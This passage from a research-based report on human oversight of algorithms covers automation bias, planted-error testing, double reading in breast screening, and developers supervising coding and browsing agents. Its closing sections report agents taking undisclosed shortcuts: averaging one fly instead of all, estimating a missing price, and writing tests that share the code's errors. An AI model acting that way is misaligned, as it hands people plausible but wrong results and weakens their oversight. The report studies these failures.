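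| What people saw | Detection rate | False override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose because people followed the AI more, and the AI was better than they were at judging prices. They didn't become better at telling its errors from its right answers. When the AI is 75 percent accurate, review helps only if the detection rate is more than three times the false override rate. The fullest display raised that ratio only from about 1.4 to 1.6. People were especially ready to follow the AI when its separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. In ordinary use, agreement might be a sign that the AI is right, so following it more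 readily in those cases wouldn't always be a mistake.

Expertise gives limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong on 66 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5 percent for lay people. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Explanations are more useful when they make the answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people received suggested routes through a network and suggested corrections to short texts. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial explanations, which left people some work to do. A caseworker could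 check a claimed income in seconds if the software pointed to the right line of a payslip. A paragraph on why the claimant seems ineligible would take longer to check and might be more persuasive.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when software shows its evidence but not its conclusion. People judged whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, with or without help from a second AI that searched the web. These results cover the 280 sentences on which the second AI was least confident. When the second AI was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the second AI was wrong, the people who saw only this evidence were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference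 that could be due to chance. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

An institution could also display the software's confidence, so that reviewers look harder at doubtful outputs. The evidence that this works is mixed. The beer-review experiment had good results, but every group that had the AI's help saw a confidence score, so we can't tell how much the score contributed. The uncertainty display that Buçinca and colleagues tested did no better than the explanation alone. In the DeepMind experiment, people who saw the verdict with its confidence were misled when the AI was wrong, even though that confidence was never above 62 percent. A confidence score is easy to display, but the reviewer still has to work out the answer.

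### Sending only the doubtful cases to review

Institutions can instead accept outputs with high confidence scores without review and send the rest to a person. Reviewers then have more time for each case and focus on the cases where the algorithm is weakest.

Jain and colleagues' AI was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time and people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also giving people the evidence raised it to 91.3 percent. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Each sentence also had several raters, whereas a claim usually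 has one caseworker.

The 280 sentences were 15 percent of the total but contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. A caseworker who has time to check 21 of 60 claims, chosen at random, would reach about 35 percent of the errors. If the benefits software's confidence were as informative as the AI's, checking the nine least certain claims would reach about 47 percent. More than half of the errors would still be in claims that nobody checked. The agency would also need to recheck some high-confidence outputs at random, in case the software began to fail without its confidence dropping.

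Other AI systems' confidence is much less informative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of dividing questions between people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on subjects from science to detecting deception. The best method raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions.

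Selective review also carries a legal risk. If nobody looks at the high-confidence outputs, they may count as solely automated decisions under European data-protection law. An agency that must involve a person in every claim could use the confidence scores to decide how long each check should take, but the quick checks might be nominal.

### Practice, feedback and written reasons

Practice can make reviewers more accurate, but it may also change what help they need. In Jain and colleagues' first round, people working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time. In a later round, after many had practised, the figure was 82.7 percent, though some of the gain may reflect who kept taking part. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. An institution that tests a screen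 design with new staff should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

Courses that warn people about automation bias are a weaker remedy. The doctors in Pakistan were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training in AI. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

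Feedback is more promising because it teaches reviewers which of their disagreements were right. The agency could recheck a random sample of claims each month and show the caseworker the results for both agreements and overrides. The review by Berger and colleagues tentatively supports this kind of feedback. Rechecking 50 claims at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours a month. Feedback after every claim would take more time and might teach the caseworker to expect no errors.

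Courts can't easily give judges balanced feedback, because outcomes are known only for released defendants. A judge who learns from those cases alone will see mistaken releases but not unnecessary detentions, and may become too strict.

The agency could also require written reasons for agreeing with the software. Polish clerks had to justify only their overrides. In the earlier calculation, if agreeing took as much effort to justify as overriding, a clerk would need to be 80 percent certain before overriding, down from 90 percent. The threshold would still be high because a clerk gets more blame for a wrong override than for a wrong agreement.

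*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation among the techniques that have reduced over-reliance, but notes that the most effective techniques often frustrate people. A caseworker who agrees with 990 recommendations would spend 33 hours writing reasons, at two minutes each. Many of the reasons would probably be standard phrases or copied from the software's own explanation. The agency could reduce both problems by asking for reasons after a random sample of decisions, whether or not the caseworker had agreed with the software.

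### Planting known errors

After making these changes, the agency needs to know whether the caseworker catches more errors. One way is to seed the queue with cases where the software's recommendation is known to be wrong. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) that screeners who spot the image learn immediately that it was a test, and that those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

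An agency would set up its own version as follows.

1. It picks claims whose right answer an expert has already established from the documents.
2. It gives some of them a wrong recommendation of a kind the software really makes, and mixes them into the ordinary queue.
3. It records whether the caseworker corrects each one, and stops any planted error before it affects a claimant.
4. It tells the caseworker afterwards which claims were tests.

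Suppose the agency wants to distinguish a caseworker who catches 80 percent of errors from one who catches 50 percent. With only a few planted errors, luck can make either look like the other. The table uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each score if every planted error is equally hard to catch.

| Planted errors | Needed to pass | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer fails |
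|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

Twenty-eight is the smallest number that keeps both risks below 5 percent. It is enough to tell these two reviewers apart reliably, but not to measure anyone's detection rate precisely. A caseworker who catches 19 of the 28 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 49 to 82 percent.

If one claim in 50 were planted, a caseworker with 60 claims a day would need a little over 23 working days to see 28 planted claims. Reviewing those 28 at seven minutes each would take just over three hours, plus the time to prepare them. The agency could get an answer sooner by planting more, but the caseworker would then see an unusually high error rate.

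The agency also has to measure false overrides, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. Measuring them requires claims on which the recommendation is known to be right, and it takes a few hundred such claims to distinguish a false override rate of 5 percent from one of 1.5 percent. The agency would do better to draw these claims from its regular rechecks than to plant them all.

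Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in only 10 percent of displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained the letter, with feedback, students found a larger share of the other targets, without a detectable rise in false alarms. In one version, students looked for two letters, but the researchers planted only one. Students found that letter more often but got no better at finding the other. If this applies to benefit claims, planting wrong incomes won't help a caseworker notice wrong household sizes.

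The tests also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that projected images sometimes look artificial, which could make them less effective. Screeners who learn to recognise these images could score well and still miss real weapons. Even with realistic images, an agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

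Reviewers may also come to trust the software too little. If it is wrong on 3 percent of claims and the agency plants an error in another 2 percent, the caseworker sees an error rate of almost 5 percent. Caseworkers might then override correct recommendations more often, especially if they could be punished for missing a planted error. Telling staff about the tests in advance and using the first results for training would reduce that risk and make the tests feel less like a trap.

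The legal tests for human review set no minimum detection rate, a gap that seeding could fill. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs, and cautions that the experiments need considerable expertise. For AI in software development, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking over time how many planted faults reviewers catch, and comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that both their automated monitors and their staff miss.

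### What a better procedure cannot supply

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that one person can be both user and overseer, as when a radiologist uses diagnostic software and corrects its output. It distinguishes having access to the signs of an error from noticing and interpreting them. Forcing functions, feedback and planted errors can help a reviewer notice and interpret the signs, but the reviewer still needs access to the relevant information.

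If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Making them record a judgement first would have produced guesses. If asked for a written reason, they could only have repeated that the diagnosis wasn't on the list. Feedback would have shown them that some denials were wrong without helping them recognise the next one. Cigna could have planted a claim that was justified only by something in the patient's file, but a doctor who never opened the file could have caught it only by luck.

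Gaube and colleagues also list authority and a workable way to intervene among the conditions for successful oversight. Recording a judgement before seeing the software's classification would have helped a Polish clerk notice errors, but the clerk would still have had to answer to the same supervisor for correcting one. Planted errors might even mislead the ministry, because clerks who knew they wouldn't be blamed for correcting a test case might override the software freely on any claim that looked like a test and leave real errors alone. To learn whether clerks felt able to disagree, the ministry could have compared the judgements they first recorded with the classifications they finally approved. If clerks often disagreed with the software in their first judgement and then approved its classification without new evidence, more training in spotting errors would not have helped.

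## Giving the oversight to someone else

The benefits agency could also move the job of checking the software from the caseworker to someone the software doesn't assist. This is the most direct answer to the circularity problem. The caseworker would use the recommendations to decide claims faster, and someone else would look for the remaining errors.

Separating the jobs doesn't make the second person better at deciding claims. If the agency bought the software because its staff made too many mistakes, a colleague will probably make just as many. But a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation will make some of those mistakes on different claims, so the agency can use the disagreements to find claims to review. A separate checker also has no queue of claims to clear and no earlier decision to defend.

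### Designing for overseers who may fail

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) builds a general scheme on this separation. It draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux applies this idea to AI, arguing that institutions should design overseers' roles on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have the wrong incentives.

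Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who help to make a decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a post stays up are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

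Either kind of overseer can lack competence or have bad incentives, which gives four problems. At the benefits agency they might look like this:

| | Caseworker (first degree) | Outside auditor (second degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can't tell when a recommendation is wrong | Doesn't know the benefit rules, or lacks the statistics to detect bias |
| Incentives | Has too little time, and gets blamed for overrides | Wants the agency to hire the same auditor next year |

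Laux proposes six principles for dealing with these problems.

| Principle | What the institution does | Problems it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Gives reasons and evidence that its overseers can do the job | All four |
| Periodical mandates | Rotates its auditors | Auditors' incentives, though new auditors may be less competent |
| Collective decisions | Has several people decide together | Both kinds of overseer's incentives, and sometimes their competence |
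| Limited powers | Has oversight bodies of similar technical skill check one another | Auditors' incentives, and perhaps their competence |
| Accountability | Allows appeals and legal claims | All four |
| Transparency | Publishes how oversight works and how well overseers perform | All four |

The principles come from democratic theory rather than experiments on overseers, and Laux is more confident that they improve overseers' incentives than their competence. Some of the principles also conflict, since an agency that often replaces its auditors will keep losing people who have learned the job.

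A second-degree overseer could defer to the software even more than the caseworker does. Laux cites experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. An untrained auditor who only compares the software's answer with the caseworker's has not formed their own judgement, and may therefore accept the software's answer too readily. An auditor who decides the claim before seeing either answer avoids this.

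### A second reader who hasn't seen the answer

Suppose the caseworker, using the software, gets 90 percent of claims right, and so does a colleague who decides the same claims from the documents alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of claims and they disagree on 18 percent. If a third person settles the disagreements and gets 90 percent of them right, errors remain in 2.8 percent of claims, down from 10 percent.

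Now suppose the colleague can see the first decision and copies it half of the time. Both are then wrong on 5.5 percent of claims and they disagree on only 9 percent, so the final error rate is 6.4 percent. Copying halves the benefit of the second reader. The real benefit would be smaller with or without copying, because claims that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others.

Without the third person, the agency would know that one of the two was wrong, but not which one. Laux similarly argues that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches would need a third person if its purpose were to improve accuracy.

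A blind second decision takes 25 minutes, so making one on every claim would cost the agency more than the software saves. The agency could afford them for claims where a mistake would do the most harm, or for those where the software's output is least certain.

### Audits, results by group and appeals

An audit covers fewer claims, so it matters which ones the auditor picks. Checking the overrides shows whether most of them were right, and so whether review helped. But it can't show how many errors the caseworker let through, because those are in claims where the caseworker and the software agreed.

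Suppose the software was wrong on 30 of 1,000 claims and the caseworker overrode it ten times, correctly each time. An audit of only the overrides would give the caseworker a perfect score, although 20 errors remain among the 990 claims where the caseworker agreed with the software. An auditor who rechecks 100 of those 990 claims at random has about a 12 percent chance of finding no errors. Rechecking 150 reduces that chance to below 4 percent, but takes 50 hours at 20 minutes per claim.

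Those 150 claims would contain about three of the 20 errors. The audit would not help the people affected by the other 17 unless the agency found out what caused the three errors and looked for more of the same kind.

Some errors are visible only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. They also describe a third layer, compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. They assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to systemic oversight because it requires data on many decisions. Green suggests that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities. This might reveal a gap like the one Albright reported in Kentucky's bail decisions.

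This takes a lot of data. Suppose caseworkers override the software in the claimant's favour for 20 of 500 people in one ethnic group and 10 of 500 in another. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time even if the caseworkers treated both groups alike. With four times as many claims and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the gap wouldn't show which decisions were wrong or whether the software had treated the groups equally.

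Appeals help individuals, but only those who know something has gone wrong and decide to complain. If wrongly refused patients appeal as rarely as Cigna expected, about 5 percent of the time, about 95 of every 100 wrongful refusals stand, however good the reviewer is. Laux points out that people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can hold an overseer to account.

Appeals also give the agency a distorted picture of its errors. People rarely appeal against a decision that wrongly favours them, and people who appeal may be more confident or better advised than those who don't. So the agency can't tell from the number of successful appeals how often its caseworkers miss the software's mistakes.

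### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides far more evidence on separate checkers than courts or welfare agencies do. In Europe, two readers usually examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a small group settles disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's programme, which requires two independent radiologists. A single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023).

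A second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers more than 250,000 mammograms from Denmark. First readers alone caught 63.7 percent of cancers, and double reading with arbitration caught 73.9 percent. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was almost the same, at 97.8 and 97.9 percent.

In other programmes the extra cancers come with more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

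In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined whether seeing the first reader's decision changes the second reader's. They used the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, some of which hid the first decision. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader did the same 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared the woman, hiding the decision made no difference. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls but not decisions to clear. This still weakens the check, because a recall that both readers agree on usually skips arbitration.

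The copying had little visible effect on the results. With the first decision hidden, the programme recalled slightly fewer women (3.96 percent, compared with 4.16) and found about as many cancers. The difference in recalls may come from differences between the centres, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

In Scotland, de Vries et al. found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. Pairs who agreed more often didn't find measurably more or fewer cancers, but with only 11 readers, the study can't rule out an effect. These professionals copied one another much less than the colleague in the calculation above, which may be why hiding the first decision changed so little.

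### When software replaces most of the second readings

MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. They could see the score from the start. On examinations scored 8 or higher, they read the images first and then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas.

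In the AI group, 7.2 percent of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had a single human reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the radiologists found and how much work it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

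| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They are the closest thing screening has to an audit of agreed cases, because they reveal errors among the women everyone had cleared. The rate was lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the results make an increase that large unlikely.

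This is strong evidence that the new procedure works at least as well as the old one, with far less reading. It doesn't show that independent second readers are unnecessary, because the second readers in the standard group weren't independent. The trial also introduced the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't separate their effects.

The designers deliberately used the score as an anchor. It was meant to make radiologists quicker to recall women with high scores and slower to recall those with low ones, an effect that Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". This improves decisions when the scores are good, but a radiologist who expects a healthy breast may be less likely to find a cancer that the software scored as low risk. The overall results show that the procedure did more good than harm, but not how often a radiologist working alone caught such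 an error by the software.

Radiologists did often override the software in the other direction. It flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did recall. Most of these overrides were probably right, since radiologists found more cancers in the AI group with hardly any more false alarms, though the recall figure doesn't show how many of the 400 had cancer.

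AI support raised cancer detection by 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and by 29 percent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because radiologists got used to the software and learned to trust it as they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. The difference could also be due to chance.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to an independent check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and that an examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, 95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports this result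 alongside MASAI's and advises against averaging them, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. In ScreenTrustCAD the AI was a separate reader whose misses a person could catch, while in MASAI it also influenced how the person read the image.

### Checkers who share the same blind spots

Two readers can miss the same thing. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Where two people had read that mammogram, both had overlooked or dismissed the signs. Similarly, two caseworkers who learned the same wrong interpretation of a benefit rule will agree on the wrong answer, and a blind second reading won't reveal the error.

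Sharing an employer can have a similar effect. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of Nick van Terheyden's claim, and only an outside reviewer found in his favour. But outside reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. Laux warns that auditors may go easy on clients who could hire them again.

Adding a second checker can also make the first one less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they identified a risk that neither would feel fully responsible. They analyzed the design only on paper, so they couldn't measure the size of this effect, but it could cancel the benefit of a second overseer. Two people who each independently catch half of the errors catch 75 percent between them. If each relaxes and catches only 30 percent, they catch 51 percent between them, hardly more than the 50 percent that one careful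 person would catch alone.

Auditors make mistakes too, so the agency might want somebody to check the auditor, and then somebody to check that person. The checks can end where facts eventually show whether a decision was right. A screening programme can learn from cancer registries which all-clears were wrong, however many people had approved them. A benefits agency can settle many disputes by checking payslips and tenancy agreements. No such facts exist for jailed defendants, so each further reviewer only adds another opinion.

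Laux suggests avoiding the endless series of overseers by having several oversight bodies with similar technical skill check one another. A competitive market for oversight might produce such bodies, but it would also give them a reason to please the agencies that pay them, which is one of the problems the scheme is meant to solve.

Separate checking takes a lot of staff time. In the Swedish trial, standard double reading took 48,444 more readings than the AI-supported procedure for about the same number of women, and many countries are short of radiologists. The checker may also know less about the case. The Allegheny County hotline workers heard the caller's allegation themselves, whereas an auditor working from the file would know only what the worker had written down and might count a good override as a mistake. The auditor could ask the worker to explain, but would then no longer be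 judging the case independently. This is much less of a problem for a second reader of a mammogram, because most of the evidence is in the image. Separate checking therefore suits decisions made from documents or images better than decisions that depend on a conversation.

### Making the agency prove that review works

All of these checks begin after an agency has chosen its algorithm. Green proposes moving the first check earlier and making the agency's leaders responsible for it. Under this "institutional oversight", an agency would have to go through two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

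In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police face recognition, because greater accuracy or better human review wouldn't make them acceptable. For other uses, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task and if outsiders can inspect how it works. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

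| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, mostly or entirely, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

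If people and the algorithm are to work together, the report must also include evidence that the people can do what the agency expects of them. Green suggests first running quick online experiments on lay people to find likely problems, then laboratory experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency must then keep monitoring how staff use it, because their behaviour can change. None of the policies Green surveyed required such tests before use.

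In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and must get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the request. State and federal agencies could follow the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

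Green's scheme deals with the circularity problem by requiring the agency to show that staff can oversee the algorithm, rather than assuming they can. An agency that can't show this may not offer human review as a safeguard. The scheme also makes it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker for missing an error when the leaders had no evidence that caseworkers could catch it.

Public approval is a less reliable test of quality. A council might approve a harmful algorithm because most voters will never be subject to it. Publishing the report at least gives critics something specific to challenge, though Laux cautions that written justifications can make answers to contested questions, such as what counts as fair, seem more certain than they are. Neither Green nor Laux tests whether agencies that follow their proposals make fewer wrong decisions. The breast-screening studies are better evidence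 for separate checking, but most of them examine people checking other people's work, not an algorithm's.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommends that the EU require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. The article argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if the trial shows that people can't prevent its biases from affecting decisions. The writer's experiment found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Laux thinks it would go too far to read such a requirement into the Commission's proposal, but wants technical standards to make companies disclose how well their overseers perform.

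The benefits agency could run a trial on old claims whose right answers it has established. Some caseworkers would decide the claims without the software and others with it, and the agency would compare both groups with the software alone. Suppose caseworkers using the software correct its errors on 3.5 percent of claims and change its right answers to wrong ones on 1.5 percent. The agency would need about 1,000 claims for an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement over the software alone, and more if caseworkers differ a lot in skill.

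Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that review will work in the office. Polish clerks might have overridden the software sensibly in a laboratory, with no supervisor to question them and no one waiting in line. A workplace trial would include these pressures, and Dane County showed that even a court can run one. Since that trial found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, the county would have had no grounds for adopting the score under Green's rule.

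A rule like Green's requires evidence for the algorithm but not for the unaided people it would assist. In the mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges made worse decisions than the software. If the city had rejected the software because the judges couldn't oversee it, defendants would have faced the same judges without it. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. But those reforms may take years or never happen. A trial that includes a group working without the algorithm would at least show how good the existing decisions are.

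## People who supervise the AI agents they use

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas the benefits software only recommends a decision to the caseworker. The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out by running programs, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. The user may approve some of these steps, watch them, or look at the result afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, points out that users leave the agent to decide how to do the task as well as to do it. The agent can misread the goal, plan badly or fail to follow its plan. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

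The user therefore has much more to check than a single recommendation. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. It would have taken a person about half an hour to read them and learn how the agents reached the answer.

This gives the circularity problem a new form. An institution that buys a risk score doubts its staff's judgement, whereas a person who uses an agent may have excellent judgement but too little time. Careful oversight would use up the time the agent was meant to save. The older form also remains, because some people use agents for tasks they couldn't do themselves.

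### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most of them used coding agents daily. The researchers found four forms of oversight work.

| Form | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the developer assigns the task | Listing things the agent may never delete, writing standing instructions |
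| Co-planning | Before the agent starts | Drafting a plan together, splitting the job into small pieces |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glancing at its log, stopping it if it takes unusually long |
| Post hoc review | Afterwards | Reading the changed code, running tests, asking for corrections |

Much of this supervision happens before the agent starts. A developer can give the agent a small, well-defined task, which makes errors less likely and the result easier to check, whereas a bail judge can't influence a risk score. The developers rarely watched their agents work, perhaps because the tasks were small enough to finish quickly.

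Reviewing the finished code was harder. One developer spent quite a bit of time working out how the agent's code worked just to make a change as small as a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

To cope with this, they took shortcuts. They skimmed the agent's summaries, assumed it had followed its plan, and trusted it on subjects they didn't know. They also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests only show that a program does what the tests check. If an agent misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake, and every test will pass. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the program should do, but added that humans would have to review the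 tests and take full responsibility for them.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects brings back the older problem of people overseeing work they are poorly equipped to judge. A developer who had released a feature written in the programming language Go told the researchers, "I did not know Go a month ago." The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but that is weak assurance from someone so new to the language.

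Other developers were stricter with serious work. One read and approved every line of it because colleagues relied on that developer to know the code, while several checked prototypes only lightly. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews don't show how many errors got through. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People with less experience or larger tasks would probably find oversight harder.

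### A right answer from one fly

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the range the laboratory accepted. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

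A quick check can help if the user knows the subject. In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. This can happen when it moves data between programming languages, because some start numbering at zero and others at one.

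According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its steps and assumptions as well as its results;
- control over what it may do and which data and tools it may use;
- intervention in time to stop or repair a failure.

In the systems they observed, companies mostly offered ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglected knowledge and observation. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything has gone wrong. The four components also leave out the overseer's motives, which Sterz and colleagues included in their conditions. A user who has all four may still approve the work without reading it because they want to go home.

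Users can't create these conditions alone, which is the main argument for sharing the duty of oversight. The company that builds an agent decides what records it keeps and how readable they are. The organisation that deploys it decides how much time users get and who may stop the agent. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want deployers to secure access to the records and give overseers time, training and authority. Otherwise, users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures that others made likely.

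The argument about who controls the conditions is convincing, but someone still has to spend time checking. The researchers who found the error with the fly were there to evaluate agents, so they had good reason to examine the steps. A biologist using the agent to finish an analysis sooner would have seen a plausible number and had little reason to look further.

### Making the agent's record easier to check

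Better displays might make checking faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that answers questions and carries out tasks by operating a web browser.

They began with its ordinary display, which lists each step with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed.

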